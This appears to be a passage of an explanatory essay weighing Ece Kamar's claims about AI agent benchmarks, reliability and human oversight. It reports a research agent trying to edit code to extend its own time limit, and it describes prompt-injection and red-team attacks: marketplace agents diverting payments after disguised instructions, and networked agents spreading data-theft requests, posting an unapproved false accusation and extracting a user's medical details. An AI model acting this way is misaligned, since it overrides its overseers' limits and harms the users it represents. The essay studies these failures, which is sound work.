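When Kamar said "in reliable ways," she claimed more than the benchmarks measured. The error margins that Fourney and colleagues report account for the limited number of tasks, but don't show whether the system would complete the same task on another attempt. Kamar's figure also fit her own lab's agents better than the best agents elsewhere, which it understated. A system called Jace.AI had 57.1% on WebArena's public leaderboard by October 2024, although the entries there were self-reported.

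The researchers had GPT-4o read Magentic-One's logs and label the causes of its failures. The most common cause was that agents kept repeating an action that didn't work, such as a fruitless search. The second most common was that they declared a task finished without checking the result. GPT-4o also powered most of the agents, so the objection about model judges applies to these labels.

An agent can be good at each step and poor at the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent must get all of them right, and success at one step doesn't depend on the others. With 90% success per step, it completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To reach 85%, it needs about 98.4% success per step, which means cutting its errors from one step in ten to about one in sixty.

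The steps in a real task are not independent. One wrong figure early on may spoil everything after it, but Magentic-One could also notice a mistake and try again. It still did worse on longer tasks. It answered 55% of GAIA's easiest questions, which generally take people no more than five steps, 33% of those that take roughly five to ten, and 23% of the longest.

### What happened to the gap

Kamar told Tech Brew that she expected innovations in memory and learning to "start closing this gap" over the next year. Her forecast was cautious, since the gap was already closing. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 15% on GAIA with plug-in tools and 14.41% on WebArena. A year later, Magentic-One scored more than twice as high on both.

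The gap between agents and humans on GAIA kept closing. By October 2025 the best GAIA score in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%. That score was on the public questions and Magentic-One's was on the hidden ones, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that agents had closed about half of the gap within the year. In June 2026 a system that combines four models reached 93.36% on the hidden questions, according to the official *GAIA Leaderboard*, slightly above the human 92%. The leaderboard lists only each system's best run, so its scores overstate how well all the systems usually perform.

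Scores on WebArena have risen more slowly. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, a vendor's tracker, lists the best score as 74.3%, still 4 points below the human score. If some of the tasks are impossible, scores may not be able to rise much further.

Kamar was therefore right about the direction and the timing, but her explanation is harder to confirm. GAIA's questions are independent, so a system that learned from one would gain little on the next. WebArena is a better test because its tasks share steps, such as finding a user's profile, which Magentic-One had to rediscover every time. Fourney and colleagues called this "exhausting and frustrating to watch". But WebOperator's result shows that a better system around an old model can greatly raise scores without the model learning anything.

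Researchers have responded to high scores by writing harder tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that evaluations meant to last for years are now mastered by models within months. WebArena-Pro has 20 web applications, up from six in WebArena, and 79 of its tasks need audio or video. In one, the agent must choose a rock song for someone going through a breakup and recommend it to a colleague by direct message. A task counts only if the agent meets every criterion. Kerboua and colleagues report a best score of 62.3%, shared by OpenAI's Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5.

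That 62.3% means that in November 2026 the best agents tested still failed at more than a third of a varied set of office and household tasks on the web. The tasks differ from those in the earlier tests, so the figure doesn't show that agents got worse after June or that they are only twice as good as in 2024. Gaia2, GAIA's successor, adds unclear instructions, changing conditions and time limits, and Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* notes that no system leads across all of them. Stronger reasoning often makes an agent too slow.

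### Scores and reliable work

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in accuracy had come with only small gains in reliability. They point to a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice after its developers had judged it capable. They also cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI.

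The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and predictability. A consistent agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, a robust one copes with faults and rewording, and a predictable one states confidence that matches its results. For consistency of outcome, an agent that completes a task with probability *p* scores (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

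An agent that always fails also scores 1. The researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how they defined reliability. Kamar used "in reliable ways" to mean getting the task done dependably, which requires both accuracy and the reliability they measured.

Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists these scores for 15 agents, with accuracy ranging from 12.9% to 79.2% but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.85. One agent with 25.7% accuracy is almost as reliable, by this definition, as the agent with 79.2%. The four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable, but the most accurate one lost 12% of its successes when the testers reworded the questions without changing their meaning.

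The page also reports a measure relevant to the weakness behind what Kamar called manipulation, a model's poor sense of what it doesn't know. The measure compares every success with every failure and counts how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent scored 0.57, the lowest of the 15, while another agent with 68.5% accuracy scored 0.80. A user who wanted to double-check only the doubtful answers would get useful guidance from the second agent's confidence and almost none from the first's.

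## Why people must stay in charge of agents

### The argument and its condition

Kamar argues for human control because agents make mistakes, and these have consequences because agents act. In December 2024, she gave Tech Brew the example of an agent that buys tickets. If a chatbot recommends the wrong flight, the traveller can still notice before paying, but an agent may already have paid. She assumes that people can catch and correct such mistakes if they understand what the agent is doing. She concludes that people must oversee AI systems, and that no agent may override their control, until these systems reach "almost a perfect performance level".

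She had set no such condition in April 2023, when she said on Microsoft Research's podcast that human eyes "are always going to be important as the final checkers". She was talking about testing then and about agents at work later, so the two views are compatible. A company might stop watching an agent's purchases once tests showed that it rarely bought the wrong ticket, but people would still have to judge the tests.

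Other remarks suggest a more lasting role for people. On the same podcast, Kamar said that AI would take over unwanted tasks "with your accountability and control, of course", and people's wish to control their own affairs doesn't depend on how often an agent errs. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which Kamar co-wrote, argues that people will remain essential even when agents are reliable, because they preserve human agency, resolve unforeseen ambiguities and help agents adapt to a changing world. The most consistent reading is that she sees checking for errors as a temporary role for people and deciding what the agent should do as a permanent one. But she didn't make this distinction to Tech Brew, whose readers could easily have concluded that people will eventually have no role.

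"Almost perfect" also has to be defined as an error rate, and the right rate depends on the task. Suppose an agent errs with probability *p*, the user catches a fraction *q* of the errors, and each error costs *L*. Checking saves *pqL* per task on average, and is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If an agent buys the wrong $400 ticket once in 100 times and the user catches four errors in five, each check saves $3.20, which may justify a minute's attention. At one error in 10,000, each check saves about three cents, so the user can stop checking. But if the agent is paying out $1 million, the same error rate makes each check worth $80. So an agent may be reliable enough to buy tickets unchecked long before it is reliable enough to move a company's money unchecked.

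### Sources, plans and informed trust

Kamar named several ways to help people check AI output. In 2023 she named citations, which she valued mainly because they gave users links to check. Citations help only if users check those links. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

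By late 2024 her lab was also working on what she called an interface layer, where people could see what agents were doing and correct or accept it. A few months later, in her WorkLab interview with Microsoft, she described the aim as "informed trust". She compared an agent to a new team member and said she wanted to know enough about its work to trust that it was going well, and to be able to step in when it wasn't.

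In her example, an agent proposes to find some information, write an email and query a database. The user can ask the agent to bring them in so they can work on the database step together, tell it to use a different database, or reject the plan and stop it. All three options let the user step in before the query runs, when they can still prevent harm. But to redirect the agent, the user has to know that there are two databases and which one is right. The plan also doesn't show the query itself, so the agent could delete records in the approved database that it should only have read.

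To meet Kamar's demand that agents not override people, developers must also set stops and limits that the agent cannot change. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test by the company Sakana AI of an agent that automates scientific research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

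### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Kamar's lab, is the fullest version of the interface she described. It adapts Magentic-One, the lab's earlier team of agents, and treats the user as another member of the team. The orchestrator writes a plan in plain language. The user can edit any step, for example to name a different database, and the agents start work only when the user accepts the plan. While the agents work, the user can pause them and take over their browser. The orchestrator can also hand a step to the user, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. Users can also trace an answer back through the agents' actions, save a successful plan for reuse, and run several tasks at once.

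The feature closest to the ticket example checks each action before it runs. Developers label every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent can scroll down a page without asking, but it needs the user's approval to upload a file. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether approval is needed. This saves the user's attention for actions that matter. But the click that buys a ticket is labelled only possibly irreversible, so the safeguard depends on another model's judgement.

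Mozannar and colleagues first tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, with language models playing the user. The agents completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, 42.6% with a simulated user that had a stronger model, and 51.9% with one that had extra information, including a human-written plan for each task. In the last case, the agents asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, though they also relied on the simulated user for the final answer in 18%. These are large gains from a little help, but they came from simulated users that knew more than the agents, so they don't show that people notice agents' mistakes.

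A study with 12 people came closer to testing that. In an hour-long session, each participant supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Many edited the plans to add their own preferences, and most found the system easy to use. Half thought approving an item for the shopping cart was unnecessary, while others wanted more approvals than were strictly needed.

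Three participants trusted the output despite doubting how the agents had got it. One noticed that the system was looking for aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website, but decided to trust it anyway. The same participant felt confident leaving tasks to run in the background because the system seemed to have so many safeguards. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests that visible safeguards can make people check less.

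### Whether people can catch the mistakes

These participants could see the agents' work and still let possible errors pass, which is a problem for Kamar's second premise. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what an agent can and can't do, can observe its work, and have real control over it. Builders tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts, which are easy to add, but neglect the knowledge and observation users need to decide when to intervene.

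Agents are hard to observe because they produce so much output. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One answered the GAIA question about presidents' birthplaces. To produce an answer of two city names, its five agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a serious fault. At a computational biology lab where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to stand for the whole group, when it should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them. The result fell within the accepted range only because that fly happened to be typical, and the scientists found the fault only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

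Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who faces a stream of mostly harmless approval requests starts approving them without reading. Over time, the user also loses the skills needed to spot a mistake, because the agent now does the work that exercised them. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a machine's failure as the machine does more of the work.

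If this is right, more errors could go unnoticed with a better agent. If an agent errs in 10% of tasks and an alert user catches 80% of the errors, 2% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If a better agent errs in only 4% of tasks but its bored user catches 40% of the errors, 2.4% do. These numbers are invented, but Passi and Singh also hold that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. Human oversight may therefore be riskiest to depend on just before agents reach the "almost perfect" level at which Kamar would let it end.

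The evidence is better for inattention than for lost skills. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research into automation, but for agents they rely partly on developers' own accounts. They also cite a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which they describe as initial evidence. The two critiques share an author, Samir Passi. According to Data & Society (2026), he is a contracted AI researcher at Microsoft, so some of this criticism comes from close to Kamar's lab.

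Kamar has a good reply to both critiques. They ask for better oversight, and neither recommends leaving agents unsupervised. Users can know enough for informed trust without reading everything. Passi and Singh similarly advise builders to show users a few cues they can act on. One biologist they observed uses a simple plot of a fly's left and right legs. The legs alternate when the fly walks, so if the two lines don't, he knows something has gone wrong. Even a good cue can miss errors. If the agent shifts every label by one video frame, for example, the plot still looks plausible.

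This reply accepts her second premise, that people can catch agents' mistakes, only if someone has designed the right cues and their employer gives them the time, expertise and authority to act. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but argue that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. They would add breaks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to test whether the overseer is still paying attention. A company that has done none of this can't cite the presence of a human as evidence that its agents are safe, and Passi and Singh warn that the human may be there mainly to take the blame.

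### Trust built on a good record

Kamar also told Tech Brew that she wanted agents to earn trust by remembering feedback. Trust built this way is based on past tasks, and it can weaken informed trust, which depends on knowing what the agent is doing now. Someone whose agent has booked the right shuttle 20 times has little reason to check the next booking.

Twenty successes in a row do not prove that an agent is reliable, because one that fails 14% of the time still has a 5% chance of completing 20 independent tasks without an error. A record of successes also depends on how well the results were checked. The fruit-fly analysis, for example, would have been recorded as a success. Magentic-UI's memory consists of plans saved from earlier tasks, so an unnoticed fault in a plan could recur every time the user runs it.

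Mitchell and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads well, and the training therefore favours confident summaries over careful work. The reward signal Kamar proposed in 2023 would have the same weakness unless developers also measured how carefully users judged the results.

The tension is manageable if the amount of checking depends on the stakes as well as the agent's record. A user could let a familiar agent book the shuttle alone but still require their own approval for every large payment. Magentic-UI's check on actions already works somewhat like this, because it labels them by whether they can be undone, regardless of the agent's past success.

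### When agents deal with one another

In the WorkLab interview, Kamar imagined her own agent, which has a lot of information about her, dealing with someone else's, and eventually a "society" of agents that represent people and organisations. She had already described some of the difficulties to Tech Brew, including authenticity (how an agent can tell whether another agent is what it claims to be) and how agents should share information across boundaries. For example, an agent with access to its user's diary and budget has to decide how much to tell a stranger's agent.

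Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied such dealings in a simulated market. Kamar was not an author, but they thanked her for her feedback. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers ordered Mexican food or hired contractors from agents for 300 businesses. They could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The researchers calculated each customer's gain as

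*V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price paid and *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice its average price. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. A meal worth $40 that costs $18 is a gain of $22, but if the customer wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the result is a loss of $18.

When the researchers gave the buying agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total gain for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and longer lists of results lowered their performance further. In the larger restaurant market, going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

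The agents also chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. This hurts the customer only when a later offer is better. Even then, the customer gets an acceptable meal at an acceptable price and sees no sign of having missed anything, so asking for approval at the moment of payment wouldn't help much.

Some of the simulated businesses cheated by inventing awards, faking reviews or writing text disguised as instructions to the buying agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the disguised instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people keep control of critical actions, especially in high-stakes transactions, and give agents more autonomy as they prove trustworthy. Kamar's position is similar.

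Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), which Kamar co-wrote, describes researchers' attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had spent weeks posting in forums, messaging and trading. In one test, the researchers sent a single message asking an agent to hand over its user's private wallet data and pass the request on. The request reached all six agents in the test group and circulated for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls at the users' expense. In another test, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against a second. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which made up supporting evidence. The accusing agent's user had neither written nor approved the post.

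Two more tests address questions Kamar raised in 2024. To test authenticity, the researchers created three accounts with official-sounding names that vouched for one another, and many agents that tried to verify a request accepted this as proof. To test information boundaries, they asked one agent to act as a helpful "onboarding buddy" to another. The first agent rewrote the request as a friendly questionnaire and obtained the other user's medical schedule and disability accommodation, though a person watching either agent would have seen only a polite conversation.

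Kamar and her colleagues later compared the two projects in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026). They observe that frontier models were nearly immune to disguised instructions in the marketplace, while even GPT-5 struggled in the network. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because their example of a resistant model is Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the network ran only OpenAI's models. They also write that malicious messages spread through more than 100 agents, but according to the original report, the platform had more than 100 agents and the test involved six.

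A few agents on the platform became wary without being specifically told to. One wrote a post about privacy, and others echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research treats this as an early sign and still recommends limits on how far and how fast messages can spread, records of what each agent told the others, and a reliable way for people to intervene. An individual user can do little of this, because tracing an attack means following messages between agents that belong to different people. For people to stay in charge of a society of agents, the platform's operator would have to oversee it too.
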